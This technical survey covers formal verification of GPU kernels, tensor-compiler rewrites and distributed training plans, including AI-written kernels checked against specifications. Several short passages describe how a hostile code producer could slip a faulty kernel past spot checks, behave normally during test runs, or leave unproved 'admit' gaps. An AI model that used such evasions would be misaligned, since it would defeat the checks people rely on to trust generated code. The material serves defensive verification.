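These rules would all be true even if every floating-point number were related to every real number, so the statement "the result ≈ the true sum" doesn't by itself rule out any result. The guarantee comes from restricting proofs to these rules, so that they can't depend on how ≈ is defined for floating-point numbers. The same proof would therefore work for exact real numbers, where ≈ means equality. This rules out a wrong index or a missing term, but not a large rounding error.

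*The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) gives an example of such an error. A simple matrix-vector multiplication differed from PyTorch's answer by up to 53.5 because it added a long list of products from left to right. Kahan summation, which tracks and corrects the rounding error, reduced the difference to about 0.03, but both versions satisfy the same Kuiper theorem.

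### Speed against cuBLAS

Martínez and colleagues compared two of their matrix multiplications with cuBLAS and with handwritten CUDA versions of the same algorithms. The matrices were 4,096 by 4,096, and the speeds are in trillions of floating-point operations per second.

| Program | GPU | Kuiper | Handwritten CUDA | cuBLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without tensor cores | RTX 3050 | 4.69 | 4.70 | 4.19 |
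| | A6000 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| | A100 | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.8 |
| with tensor cores | RTX 3050 | 21.4 | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| | A6000 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 113.2 |
| | A100 | 103.5 | 105.8 | 260.2 |

Kuiper's code is about as fast as the handwritten code, so the proofs add no run-time overhead. Kuiper's programs are slower than cuBLAS because they lack some of its optimizations. The gap is largest on the A100, where Kuiper reaches only 40% of cuBLAS's speed with tensor cores. That GPU can copy data into shared memory in the background, which Kuiper doesn't yet support.

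The main drawback is the work of writing the proof. The tensor-core program takes 2,738 lines of Kuiper to produce 137 lines of CUDA, and also relies on large libraries of general proofs.

AI agents can do much of this work. Martínez and Sorensen had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 write Kuiper programs for all 100 tasks in KernelBench's first level, with a human reviewing the results. KernelBench's test for softmax would accept a program that outputs all zeros, because the correct values are below 0.00001 and the test tolerates errors of 0.0001. Such a program couldn't satisfy a Kuiper specification of softmax, because the correct values aren't zero in exact arithmetic.

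Martínez and Sorensen compare their results to PCC, but a few of the proofs still have gaps. F\* lets a programmer write "admit" to accept a statement without proof, and the proofs accept some facts about which memory is visible to which threads this way. The researchers scan the agents' code for "admit" and similar commands. A code consumer would have to do the same and reject any gap it hadn't approved in advance. The agents' programs also aren't yet as fast as hand-tuned CUDA.

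### Optimizing a program that is already proved

In Kuiper, the programmer proves the final, optimized program correct, while in OptiGPU, the programmer proves a simple CPU program correct and then turns it into a fast GPU program in small steps, each of which updates the proof. In *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation*, de Castelnau (2026) builds OptiGPU as an extension of OptiTrust, which does the same for CPU code.

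The input is ordinary C-like code with contracts in separation logic. For a function that sums an array, the contract gives permission to read the array and requires the return value to equal the sum. The programmer then writes a script of transformations, such as splitting a loop or dividing a matrix into tiles.

Suppose a loop squares each element of an array x and then adds one to it. A transformation can split this into two loops, and it has to give each new loop a contract. If v is the original value of x[i], the contracts for one pass are:

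```
original loop:   x[i] ↦ v    becomes  x[i] ↦ v² + 1
first new loop:  x[i] ↦ v    becomes  x[i] ↦ v²
second new loop: x[i] ↦ v²   becomes  x[i] ↦ v² + 1
```

The transformation gets the middle state from OptiTrust's type checker, which worked it out while checking the original loop. The type checker then checks the new program. If a bug in a transformation breaks the program, this check fails, so nobody has to trust the transformations. In terms of proof-carrying code, the transformations are the untrusted code producer and the type checker is the consumer.

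*Preserving provability over GPU program optimizations with annotation-aware transformations*, by Şakar, Safari and colleagues, also optimizes code and annotations together, but it starts from an already verified GPU program. OptiGPU applies most of its transformations while the program is still CPU code, and converts the loops to GPU threads near the end.

One of OptiGPU's two test programs transposes a matrix. In the optimized version, one loop copies a 32 × 32 tile into shared memory and a second writes it out with its rows and columns swapped. After the first loop, OptiGPU treats each element as still belonging to the thread that wrote it. The second loop needs the elements in a different order, so the type checker rejects the program unless a barrier comes between the loops. In this case OptiGPU inserted the barrier automatically.

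OptiGPU also records which threads are running each piece of code. A barrier may appear only where a whole block is running, and a load or store only where a single thread is. A programmer therefore can't put a barrier inside a branch that only some of the block's threads take, which is the error that Kuiper can miss. OptiGPU's language has no endless loops. But these guarantees depend on rules for GPU operations that OptiGPU assumes as axioms and that nobody has yet proved sound.

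On an RTX 5060, the transposition ran at 87% of the speed of NVIDIA's sample code. The array sum ran at 85% of the speed of the sample it imitated and 79% of the speed of NVIDIA's fastest version. Both gaps come from unfinished parts of OptiGPU, such as its clumsy index calculations. OptiGPU doesn't yet support tensor cores, atomic operations or background copies.

The savings in proof effort were mixed. For the transposition, 9 lines of annotations and a 57-line script produced the 359 lines of annotations in the final program. For the sum, the annotations and script took 228 lines, more than the 180 lines of annotations they produced.

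### Languages with lighter guarantees

Other languages require less work from the programmer but prove less. Descend adapts Rust's ownership rules to GPUs, and its type system rules out data races and deadlocks. But de Castelnau explains that it recognizes only a fixed set of ways to divide an array among threads, and that the programmer must mark code that divides it any other way as unsafe, which turns off the check. Descend also doesn't support tensor cores or asynchronous operations.

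Prism, presented in *Modular GPU Programming with Typed Perspectives* (Bansal, Sainati et al., 2025), focuses on operations that several threads must carry out together. One example is a tensor-core instruction that needs all 32 threads of a warp. In CUDA, a programmer might select threads 0 to 29, which are too few, or threads 1 to 32, which belong to two different warps, and the result is undefined in both cases. Prism gives each piece of code a perspective, a type that records which group of threads is running it, and accepts the instruction only in an aligned group of 32. It also rejects a branch inside that group if the condition can differ between threads.

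Bansal and colleagues proved, for a small model of Prism, that each operation always runs with the perspective it needs. They report that Prism code using both tensor cores and asynchronous copies runs on an H100 at speeds comparable to hand-optimized CUDA. The tradeoff is that Prism places the synchronization itself, and de Castelnau notes that Prism gives weaker guarantees against data races than Descend.

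Exo-GPU brings Exo, a language for optimizing programs through explicit rewrites, to GPUs. Martínez and colleagues class Exo with the languages that guarantee only part of correctness, by restricting which programs they accept. Exo still lets users add their own operations if these pass a safety check.

None of these three languages proves that the numbers are right. Kuiper and OptiGPU do, but they demand far more from the programmer.

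### What a code consumer could check

None of these systems carries its proof down to PTX, so a consumer who receives only the PTX has no proof to check. Kuiper and OptiGPU drop the permissions, contracts and invariants when they print CUDA code, which NVIDIA's compiler then translates into PTX.

The consumer could instead ask for the source program, check it and compile it. The consumer would not have to trust the producer, but would have to trust every tool used after the check. Martínez and Sorensen list Kuiper's trusted components as F\*, Z3, the program that extracts CUDA code, the GPU compiler and the model of the hardware. This is a much larger trusted computing base than Necula and Lee's five pages of C. The logic itself is better supported, since *PulseCore* gives machine-checked proofs of the separation logic that Kuiper extends.

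The extraction program also does some optimization. NVIDIA's compiler failed to simplify the index (i/n)·n + (i mod n) to i, so Martínez and colleagues added a rule for this to the extraction program. The rule is correct, but extraction happens after the last check, so a wrong rule could corrupt the CUDA code without being caught.

OptiGPU's final program, before the translation to CUDA, comes closer to a certificate. It contains all its annotations (about four lines per line of code in the transposition and two in the sum), so a consumer could check it without seeing the script or the transformations. OptiTrust has little proof automation, so the annotations sometimes have to establish even that a number equals itself. This is tedious for the programmer, but it means the consumer's checker wouldn't need a solver. However, annotations can also use functions whose contracts the type checker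 accepts without proof, so the consumer would have to decide in advance which functions to allow.

The consumer would still have to trust OptiGPU's translation to CUDA, which nobody has verified. In OptiGPU, each barrier call covers only one permission, so the translator merges neighboring calls into a single CUDA barrier. Merging them is probably safe, because a CUDA barrier synchronizes more memory than any one of the original calls, but that argument is informal.

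## Tensor programs: proofs by rewriting the computation graph

OptiGPU transforms loops in small steps and checks the program after each one. Machine-learning compilers also work in small steps, but start with the computation graph, before any GPU kernel exists. Each step applies a rewrite rule, which is a claim that two small patterns of operations give the same result.

Suppose a model multiplies the same input X by two weight matrices, V and W. One common rule puts V and W side by side, does a single larger multiplication and splits the result:

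```
XV and XW  =  the left and right parts of X[V W]
```

To apply a rule, the compiler finds the rule's first pattern in the graph and replaces it with the second. The rest of the graph receives the same tensors as before, so the program still computes the same function. A chain of such replacements proves that the original and final graphs are equivalent, if every rule is correct and the compiler applied each one only where it fits.

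### Keeping every version in an e-graph

The order of the replacements matters. *Equality Saturation for Tensor Graph Superoptimization* (Yang, Phothilimthana and colleagues, 2021) gives the example (a × 2) / 2. A compiler might replace a × 2 with a bit shift, which is usually faster. But then it can no longer cancel the 2s to reduce the whole expression to a.

An e-graph avoids this problem by keeping every version. It sorts expressions into classes whose members are all equal, and each operation takes whole classes as its inputs. Suppose a program computes (AB)ᵀ, the transpose of AB, where A is 2 × 3 and B is 3 × 4. The compiler applies the rule (xy)ᵀ = yᵀxᵀ:

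| Class | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | B |
| 3 | class 1 × class 2 | class 1 × class 2 |
| 4 (output) | transpose of class 3 | transpose of class 3, or class 5 × class 6 |
| 5 | | transpose of class 2 |
| 6 | | transpose of class 1 |

The output class now contains both (AB)ᵀ and BᵀAᵀ. Bᵀ is 4 × 3 and Aᵀ is 3 × 2, so BᵀAᵀ is 4 × 2, the same shape as (AB)ᵀ. The product AᵀBᵀ would be undefined because the inner dimensions, 2 and 4, don't match.

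The new version has two transpositions instead of one, but it leads to a simpler program if A is itself the transpose of a stored matrix W. Class 6 then contains (Wᵀ)ᵀ, and the rule (xᵀ)ᵀ = x merges it with the class of W. The product in the output class refers to all of class 6, so the output class now also contains BᵀW. This has one transposition, one fewer than the original program, (WᵀB)ᵀ. A compiler that rejected the first step for adding a transposition would never have found BᵀW.

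When the rules add nothing new, or time runs out, the compiler picks the version it estimates will run fastest. This method is called equality saturation. Yang and colleagues used it to find graphs that ran up to 16% faster than those from an earlier optimizer, which applied rules one after another, and their search was 48 times faster on average.

A checker can also use an e-graph to verify someone else's optimization. It puts the original and optimized programs into one e-graph, applies the rewrite rules, and checks whether the two outputs end up in the same equivalence class. If they do, the programs are equivalent. Otherwise, the programs may differ, or the checker may lack a rule needed to prove them equivalent.

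### Rules with conditions

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it might seem that a constant factor can move outside it:

```
relu(a·x) = a·relu(x)
```

The rule relu(a·x) = a·relu(x) is true only if a is at least zero. With x = 2 and a = 0.5, both sides are 1, but with a = −1, the left side is relu(−2) = 0 and the right side is −2. A compiler can confirm that a isn't negative if a is a constant in the program or the result of an exponential. If a is a trained weight, the compiler has to check its value, and the proof then covers only models in which that weight isn't negative.

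*Unleashing the Power of Equality Saturation for Tensor Program Superoptimization* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents EquiForge, an optimizer with a rule that moves a division from before a matrix multiplication to after it. The divisor must not be zero. EquiForge uses this rule to derive a program like FlashAttention from the ordinary definition of attention, where the divisor is a sum of exponentials and so is always positive in exact arithmetic.

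Other conditions concern shapes. One implementation of GPT-2 cuts a tensor into pieces 512 columns wide, and another cuts it into three parts. These are the same operation if the tensor has 1,536 columns, but if it had 1,600, the first would produce four pieces.

### Proving a rule for tensors of every size

The algebraic simplifier in XLA, Google's compiler for machine-learning programs, has 175 rewrite rules, and 61 of them have preconditions. Its developers test the rules and often restrict them to cases they are sure about. For example, they wrote in a code comment that combining two kinds of padding is nontrivial and that they had chosen not to consider it.

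*TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proves such rules automatically for tensors of any size and with any number of axes. In one of its examples, the left side of a rule keeps the first half of a tensor along every axis, and the right side keeps every second element. Both sides then set an element to zero if all its indices are at least 1, counting from 0. The two sides are equal for tensors with one axis, where only the first element is kept, but can differ for tensors with more axes.

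For the vector (5, 6, 7, 8), the left side keeps (5, 6), the right side keeps (5, 7), and both become (5, 0). The rule is true for all vectors. For a 4 × 4 matrix containing 1 to 16 in order, the results are different:

```
left side:   1  2        right side:   1  3
             5  0                      9  0
```

TensorRight leaves the length of each axis as an unknown, so the solver Z3 can check all lengths at once. It can't do the same with the number of axes, so it computes how many axes a counterexample could need. The mismatch between 2 and 3 needs two axes, one along which the two sides read different positions and one where an index of 0 keeps the element from becoming zero. Removing the other three axes from a five-axis counterexample would still leave a counterexample. So if a rule has no counterexample with up to the computed number of axes, it has none with more.

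TensorRight proved 115 of XLA's 175 rules, 108 of them in under a second each. It also proved a version of the padding rule without the restriction. Seventeen of the 115 involve sums of unknown length and needed help from the user, usually a hint about which terms on the two sides correspond. TensorRight can't express the 29 rules that depend on how a tensor is laid out in memory, such as those for reshaping. It also uses exact arithmetic. *Axon* (2026) adapts the method to check an optimizer's transformations, but fixes the number of axes.

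These proofs depend on Z3's answers. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes an extension that makes Z3 write a certificate whenever it reports that no counterexample exists. Steps that Z3 can't yet justify appear as explicit holes, and a consumer would have to reject any certificate that contains one.

### What a certificate would hold

Even a proved rule can give wrong results if the compiler applies it in the wrong place. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes such a bug. The running totals of a repeated constant c are c, 2c, 3c and so on, so XLA can replace the additions with multiplications. One program converted 1.75 to an integer, which made it 1, and then back to floating point before computing the totals, which should have been 1, 2, 3 and 4. XLA ignored the conversions, used 1.75 as c, and returned 1.75, 3.5 and so on.

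A certificate for each rewrite would let a consumer catch this. Here is what one might contain for a compiler that turns relu(0.5·(WᵀB)ᵀ) into 0.5·relu(BᵀW):

| Step | Rule | Position in the graph | Match | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (xy)ᵀ = yᵀxᵀ | the tensor multiplied by 0.5 | x = Wᵀ (2 × 3), y = B (3 × 4) | inner sizes agree: 3 = 3 |
| 2 | (xᵀ)ᵀ = x | second factor of the new product | x = W (3 × 2) | none |
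| 3 | relu(a·x) = a·relu(x) | the output | a = 0.5, x = BᵀW (4 × 2) | 0.5 ≥ 0 |

The proof checker starts with its own copy of the original graph. At each step, it confirms that the rule's left side matches the graph at the stated position, works out the shapes, checks the rule's condition and makes the replacement. After the last step, it compares the result with the optimized graph it received. If the original program contained −0.5 instead of 0.5, step 3 would fail. For a condition that is harder to check, the certificate could include a separate proof.

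The consumer has to trust this checker, the list of rules and the definitions of the operations, but not the e-graph, the cost estimates or the search. A single false rule could undo the guarantee, as in BCF's checker for Linux, so each rule should come with a proof like TensorRight's.

E-graphs can already produce such lists of steps. *Small Proofs from Congruence Closure* (Flatt, Coward and colleagues, 2022) added this feature to egg, a popular e-graph library. Egg records why it merged each pair of expressions. To show that two expressions are equal, it follows these records from one to the other. If they are equal only because their inputs are, egg proves the inputs equal in the same way.

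Such proofs can be slow to check. On six circuit designs from Intel, the optimization took less than a minute, but an existing verification tool needed 4.7 hours to replay the proofs. Shorter proofs cut this to 2.3 hours. Checking tensor rewrites should be much faster, because most steps need only pattern matching and a little arithmetic on shapes.

*Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes nearly the whole arrangement for Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners. In it, an untrusted e-graph optimizer proposes a sequence of rewrites, and a checker recomputes every intermediate program. For neural networks, *TorchLean* (2026) defines the meaning of a computation graph in Lean and treats the outputs of other verifiers as certificates to check against that definition.

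The recent systems for checking optimized tensor programs don't produce certificates. Prism, Emerge and DIRIGO, described below, return a verdict, sometimes with a counterexample or the location of a mismatch, so a consumer who didn't trust the producer would have to run them again. Prism and Emerge both build on egg, so adding certificates to them may not take much work.

Certificates for graph rewrites would also miss many compiler bugs. Cano and colleagues' tools, which include AI agents, have led to fixes for more than 142 bugs in XLA's compiler for Google's TPU chips. Of the defects the researchers classified, about 25% were in graph simplifications and rewrites, and 43% were in the low-level code generation that follows. These shares partly reflect which parts of the compiler the tools searched.

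### Prism checks a family of programs at once

*Prism* (Wu, Padon and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the GPU language of the same name, searches for fast GPU programs that compute the same function as a given graph. It tries many ways of dividing the work among thread blocks. Earlier optimizers of this kind had to check each number of blocks separately, but Prism leaves the number as an unknown and checks the whole family of programs together.

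To do this, they treat splitting, copying and recombining tensors as operations with their own rules. By one rule, splitting the columns of A and the rows of B the same way across blocks, multiplying the matching pieces and adding the results gives AB. For example, the row (1, 2, 3, 4) times the column (5, 6, 7, 8) is 70. Two blocks get 17 and 53, and four blocks get 5, 12, 21 and 32, which also add up to 70. Prism puts the original graph and the candidate into an e-graph, applies about 70 such rules, and accepts the candidate if the rules prove the two graphs' outputs equal.

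Prism's programs were the fastest or tied for fastest in all ten tests, which covered five common parts of language models in two sizes each. They ran up to 2.2 times as fast as programs from the best earlier optimizer of this type.

Nobody has proved the rules. The researchers reviewed them by hand and tested every generated GPU kernel on random inputs, and all the kernels passed. The rules are also incomplete, so Prism can't use them to prove, for example, that T + T equals 2T. A missing rule can only make Prism overlook a good program. TensorRight's method might prove some of the rules, but the ones about splitting tensors among blocks would need new definitions. A consumer would also have to trust the program that turns Prism's graphs into CUDA code.

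### Comparing two implementations of a large model

Developers often implement the same model more than once. Hugging Face's Transformers library has a readable reference version of many models, and vLLM has a version built for speed. The two may use different operations, store the same weights in different layouts, and combine steps differently. E-graph checkers such as the one in *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) already existed for models split across devices, but writing their rules by hand for every pair of libraries would take too much work.

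Emerge, which Zhan, Xia and colleagues (2026) present in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, finds the rules itself. It runs both versions on the same inputs and looks for intermediate tensors with nearly the same values. For GPT-2, it notices that an operation called addmm in one version gives the same result as one called linear in the other, and proposes a rule:

```
linear(a, cᵀ, b) = addmm(b, a, c)
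```

Values could match on a few inputs by coincidence, so Emerge tries to prove each proposed rule with Z3. If a rule involves an operation Z3 can't analyse, Emerge tests the rule on random inputs instead. It then adds the rule to an e-graph containing both models and moves on to the next operations.

Emerge reported equivalence for all five model families in the main test. The checks took from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to almost six minutes for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Emerge also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new issues, all of which developers confirmed. In one of the new issues, both libraries, when using certain fast attention routines, ignored a GPT-2 setting that controls how attention scores are scaled.

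The verdicts are not full proofs, because Emerge proved only 64 of the 86 rules it used across the five families and tested the other 22. These counts include a rule once for each model that needed it. The tested rules include those for fused attention, one of the most complicated parts of a model. As with RESOLVE, a hostile producer could get a faulty attention kernel past such tests. A proof about the GPU kernel, such as one from LARK, could replace the tests, and the e-graph could then use the theorem like any other rule.

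### DIRIGO checks one output entry for all inputs

Prism and Emerge start from graphs, but many programs mix PyTorch operations with handwritten CUDA code. DIRIGO, described by Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, handles these programs without a list of graph rewrites. It compares one entry of the output for every input, whereas a normal test compares the whole output for one input.

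In one of their examples, the program should add up 64 numbers for each output entry, but a wrong loop bound drops half of them. The program then applies GELU, a smooth approximation of ReLU that is almost zero for strongly negative inputs. With KernelBench's random inputs, both the full and the half sum are strongly negative, so the correct and faulty programs return almost the same answer. In 400,000 simulated output entries, the largest difference was 0.0005, far below the test's tolerance of 0.01.

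DIRIGO traces one output entry back through the program to get a formula for it in terms of the inputs. It does the same for the reference, then uses Z3 to search for inputs that make the two formulas differ. Once the entry is fixed, every array index in the formulas is an ordinary number, which makes them much easier for Z3 to solve. To prove the programs equivalent, DIRIGO has to repeat this for every entry. It usually checks as many entries as it can in four minutes.

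Biberstein and colleagues ran it on 6,988 AI-written GPU programs that had passed KernelBench's tests:

| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| bug found | 600 |
| all checked entries correct (at least five) | 3,341 |
| ran out of time | 1,175 |
| unsupported | 1,872 |

Of the 600 buggy programs, 374 broke CUDA's rules, for example with data races, and 226 computed the wrong function. With more time, DIRIGO checked every output entry of 1,646 programs and found them correct. These programs have equivalence proofs, which assume that DIRIGO's model of the GPU and Z3 are correct. DIRIGO uses exact arithmetic. By default, it also treats two slightly different formulas for GELU as equal, so a consumer would have to decide whether to allow that substitution.

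For programs that DIRIGO checks only in part, confidence depends on the researchers' Output-Space Hypothesis, which is that likely bugs in tensor programs show up on few possible inputs but in many output entries. Their evidence is that DIRIGO caught 218 of the 226 wrong computations at the first entry it checked. In all but 13, every sampled entry was wrong.

This is good evidence about the bugs DIRIGO found, but those are the ones it was most likely to find. A bug that affects one entry in a million would probably have left its program among the 3,341. The rarest bug it found affected about one entry in a thousand and took 1,289 checks to detect. DIRIGO improves its chances of finding rare bugs by first checking the edges of tensors and the entries that the code treats as special cases.

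The hypothesis also covers only accidental bugs. A hostile producer could deliberately corrupt a single entry, perhaps using index arithmetic that doesn't look like a special case. If the output has a million entries, five random checks would have a 5 in a million chance of finding the bad one. So PCC would need the complete check. DIRIGO could fully check an estimated 58% of the programs without known bugs in under an hour each, using 40 threads, but the slowest would take about seven years.

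### Programs whose graph depends on the data

These methods generally need a program that performs the same operations on tensors of the same shapes, whatever values the tensors contain. DIRIGO also requires that memory addresses not depend on those values. A tool can then record the graph once and use it to reason about every input. Otherwise, the recorded graph describes only the path the program took for one input.

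Many machine-learning programs already meet the first requirement because compilers impose it too. JAX, Google's framework for numerical programs, records a function once for each set of input shapes and reports an error if an ordinary "if" depends on a tensor's value. PyTorch's compiler either splits the graph there or fails. All the tasks in KernelBench's first three levels meet the requirement.

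DIRIGO tests this requirement by running a program several times on different inputs and comparing the recorded operations. A hostile program could behave normally in those runs and take another path later. The consumer can prevent this by running the graph it checked instead of the program that produced it.

The restriction excludes some important programs. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, so the operations depend on the text. Text generation usually stops when the model outputs an end marker, so the number of steps depends on the data. An operation that keeps only the nonzero elements of a tensor produces an output whose size depends on the tensor's values. DIRIGO also doesn't support a custom GPU kernel that looks up word vectors by token number, because the kernel reads from addresses that depend on its input.

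Some of these programs can be rewritten to have a fixed graph. JAX and PyTorch both have a conditional operation that puts both branches into the graph, and a proof would then have to cover both. A mixture-of-experts model could run every subnetwork on every token and multiply the unwanted results by zero. Its graph would then be fixed, but it would lose the computational savings that are the reason for using such a model.

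## Distributed training: the parallel plan and the code that runs it

A computation graph can also describe work that runs on thousands of GPUs. A large training job needs two proofs. One covers the parallel plan, which determines where each piece of each tensor goes, what each device computes, and which collective operations combine the results. The other covers the host program, which carries out the plan for weeks while it loads data, saves progress and handles hardware failures.

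### A product split across two devices

Suppose a program multiplies the row [1, 2] by the column [3, 4]. One device would compute 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. A plan for two devices gives 1 and 3 to device 0, and 2 and 4 to device 1. The devices compute partial results of 3 and 8, and an all-reduce then adds these and leaves the sum, 11, on both devices.

| Plan | Device 0 ends with | Device 1 ends with |
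|---|---|---|
| all-reduce that sums | 11 | 11 |
| no all-reduce | 3 | 8 |
| all-reduce that averages | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The two faulty plans don't crash, because each device still ends with one number, as the rest of the program requires. Averaging 3 and 8 to get 5.5 would be correct if they were weight changes that two devices had computed from one training example each, and the single-device program averaged over examples. The only way to tell which plan is right is to compare them with the single-device program.

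Another common mistake is to combine results from the wrong devices. Suppose devices 2 and 3 multiply a different row, [5 6], by the same column. Their partial results are 15 and 24, which add up to 39. If the plan puts all four devices in one group, every device gets 50.

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports between 25 and 28 bugs specific to parallelization in each of three training systems. Such bugs are hard to find by testing, because rounding makes the distributed program's numbers differ slightly from the original's even when the plan is correct, and nobody can run a full-size model on one device for comparison. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a faulty program that trained for 4,000 iterations, more than six hours, before its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) differed from the correct program's by 3%.

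### TrainVerify's proof by stages

TrainVerify compares the plan's graph with the graph of the single-device program. Both graphs cover a whole training iteration, including the model's output, the weight changes computed from it, and the metrics that developers watch.

TrainVerify connects the two graphs with lineage, a record of how to rebuild a tensor of the original program from its pieces in the plan. The pieces may be copies of the tensor, parts to join end to end, or partial results to add. The plan is correct if, for every input, the rebuilt tensors equal the originals.

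A formula for an entire model would be far too large for the solver Z3, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into stages at the tensors that have lineage. For each stage, Z3 assumes that the lineage is right for the inputs and proves that it is right for the outputs. In the example, let y be the original product, p0 and p1 the partial results, and r0 and r1 the devices' final results:

```
Multiplication:  the row and column are correctly split  ⇒  y = p0 + p1
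All-reduce:      y = p0 + p1  ⇒  r0 = y and r1 = y
```

Together these statements prove the plan correct. If the all-reduce is missing, r0 is p0, which needn't equal p0 + p1, so the second proof fails. TrainVerify checks many stages at once and accepts the plan only if every stage passes. Each stage relies only on earlier ones, so the reasoning isn't circular.

Lineage inside the model works like the loop invariants in Necula's scheme. The code producer can supply it, because if it is wrong, some stage will have no proof. But the code consumer would have to specify the lineage of the model's inputs and final outputs. Otherwise, the producer could redefine what counts as the right answer.

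#### Two entries instead of thousands

A single stage can still contain millions of numbers, so TrainVerify shrinks the tensors, and a dimension of 4,096 might become 2. It can't always become 1, because a sum with only one term wouldn't test the addition.

The argument for shrinking relies on most tensor operations reading their inputs in regular patterns. Suppose entry i of the output comes from position a·i + b in the original program and position c·i + d in the plan. If the positions agree for i = 0, then b = d. If they also agree for i = 1, then a = c, so they agree for every i. Checking only entry 0 could miss the difference between copying every element and copying every second element, since both start at position 0.

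Lu and colleagues prove that this reasoning extends to operations that apply one formula at regularly spaced positions, and use induction for sums. Operations that don't fit this pattern, such as looking up word vectors, need separate treatment. The researchers also write the shrinking rules for each operation by hand, so a consumer would have to trust those rules as well as the theorem.

#### Plans for up to 8,192 GPUs

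The researchers checked plans for two families of language models on a single machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 TB of memory.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GPUs in the plan | Checking time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8 | 512 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3 | 70 | 512 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3 | 405 | 8,192 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 128 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 236 | 512 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 2,048 | 9.0 |

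Nine hours is short compared with a job that will run for weeks. TrainVerify also caught all 14 known bugs that the researchers reproduced in a plan for eight GPUs, each within a minute. It found three new kinds of fault in plans from nnScaler, the training framework it works with. In one, the plan split a text across devices but didn't split the table of position codes to match, so each device applied the codes for the start of the text to its own piece.

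TrainVerify uses exact arithmetic and relies on Z3's answers without a certificate. Both of its graphs come from nnScaler, so if nnScaler represents the model incorrectly, the same mistake could appear in both. One metric, the overall size of the weight changes, is computed by code outside nnScaler's graph. Lu and colleagues add an equivalent calculation by hand, and the proof covers that calculation, not the original code.

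Some plans deliberately compute something slightly different from the original. For example, DeepSeek-V3 reduces communication by sending each token only to subnetworks on some of the machines. TrainVerify lets the user replace such a step with its exact version before the check. The proof then covers the modified plan rather than the one that will run, so a consumer would have to approve each replacement.

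### Equality saturation for production frameworks

Scalify, from September 2025, is much faster because it doesn't reason about individual numbers. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* describes how it puts both graphs into one e-graph and uses rules to track how each distributed tensor relates to its original. For the two-device product, the rules give:

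| Operation | How the distributed tensor relates to the original |
|---|---|
| load the row and column | each device has a part |
| multiply | each device has a partial result |
| all-reduce with a sum | each device has a full copy |

If the all-reduce is missing, a partial result reaches an operation that requires a full copy. No rule applies, so Scalify reports the line of source code where the two graphs stop matching.

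Scalify also checks the order of elements within a tensor. Suppose a program has two sentences of three tokens each, stored as a1, b1, a2, b2, a3, b3, and needs one row per sentence:

```
cut into two rows:             a1 b1 a2  /  b2 a3 b3
cut into three and transpose:  a1 a2 a3  /  b1 b2 b3
```

Both results have the right shape, but the first mixes the sentences. One of Amazon's frameworks had a bug of this kind, which took developers a long time to track down.

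On a six-core computer with 16 GB of memory, Scalify checked Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters in 2 minutes 37 seconds, and Mixtral 8x22B, a mixture-of-experts model, in 3 minutes 1 second. It saves time by reusing its result for layers with the same structure. It detected 17 of 19 known bugs, missing two that arose outside the graph, and found five new ones in two Amazon frameworks. One of the bugs it caught was a mismatch in numerical precision, which TrainVerify can't detect because it uses exact arithmetic.

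Scalify's paper says TrainVerify takes days on the 405-billion-parameter model, but Lu and colleagues report eight hours. Even with the corrected figure, the comparison is uneven, because Scalify checked graphs for running trained models on 32 processor cores of Amazon's AI chips, while TrainVerify checked full training iterations for up to 8,192 GPUs. Scalify's developers say the method would also work for training, but it doesn't yet support pipeline parallelism (placing different layers on different devices), which most of TrainVerify's test plans use.

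Scalify's guarantee also depends on 25 general rules, written by hand in about 6,500 lines of code. The developers describe the rules as sound but give no machine-checked proof, so a consumer would have to trust them all.

### TTrace compares the numbers

TTrace tests the actual programs by running them and does not prove them correct. It gives a distributed program and a single-device version the same weights and data, runs one training iteration of each, and compares the intermediate tensors. Developers can use a smaller version of the model so that it fits on one device.

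It is hard to decide how large a difference to allow. TTrace runs the single-device program twice, the second time with random changes to its input about the size of a rounding error. The differences between the two runs show how much the model amplifies such errors, and TTrace uses them to set a limit for each tensor. A missing all-reduce that leaves 3 instead of 11 gives an error of 73%, far more than rounding would normally cause.

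One faulty layer can make every later tensor wrong, so TTrace can find the source by giving each part of the model the same input in both programs. Only the faulty part then produces a different output. Jiang and colleagues report that TTrace detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework.

Jiang and colleagues considered using a solver, but found it infeasible to trace complex training programs that contained custom GPU kernels. TTrace runs those kernels and the communication library as they are, so it can detect errors that a proof about the plan would miss. But it examines only one iteration, and a bug with a small effect on that iteration could stay within the limits. Like RESOLVE's tests, it offers little protection against a hostile producer.

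### Two collectives in opposite orders

Even with a correct plan, the job can hang if the host programs call collective operations in different orders. Suppose two GPUs both have to take part in collectives A and B, and each GPU runs its operations from a single queue. If GPU 0 calls A and then B, while GPU 1 calls B and then A, GPU 0 waits in A for GPU 1, and GPU 1 waits in B for GPU 0. Neither GPU can join the collective the other is waiting in, because it has to finish its own first.

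In *Comprehensive Deadlock Prevention for GPU Collective Communication*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain that GPUs that call A and B in opposite orders don't always deadlock. If each GPU puts A and B in separate queues and has room to run both, both will finish. They still block if there isn't enough room, or if each GPU pauses between its two calls until all its earlier work is complete. Some ordinary operations cause this pause implicitly, including certain CPU-side memory allocations. One reported PyTorch hang disappeared when someone added a delay before the allocation.

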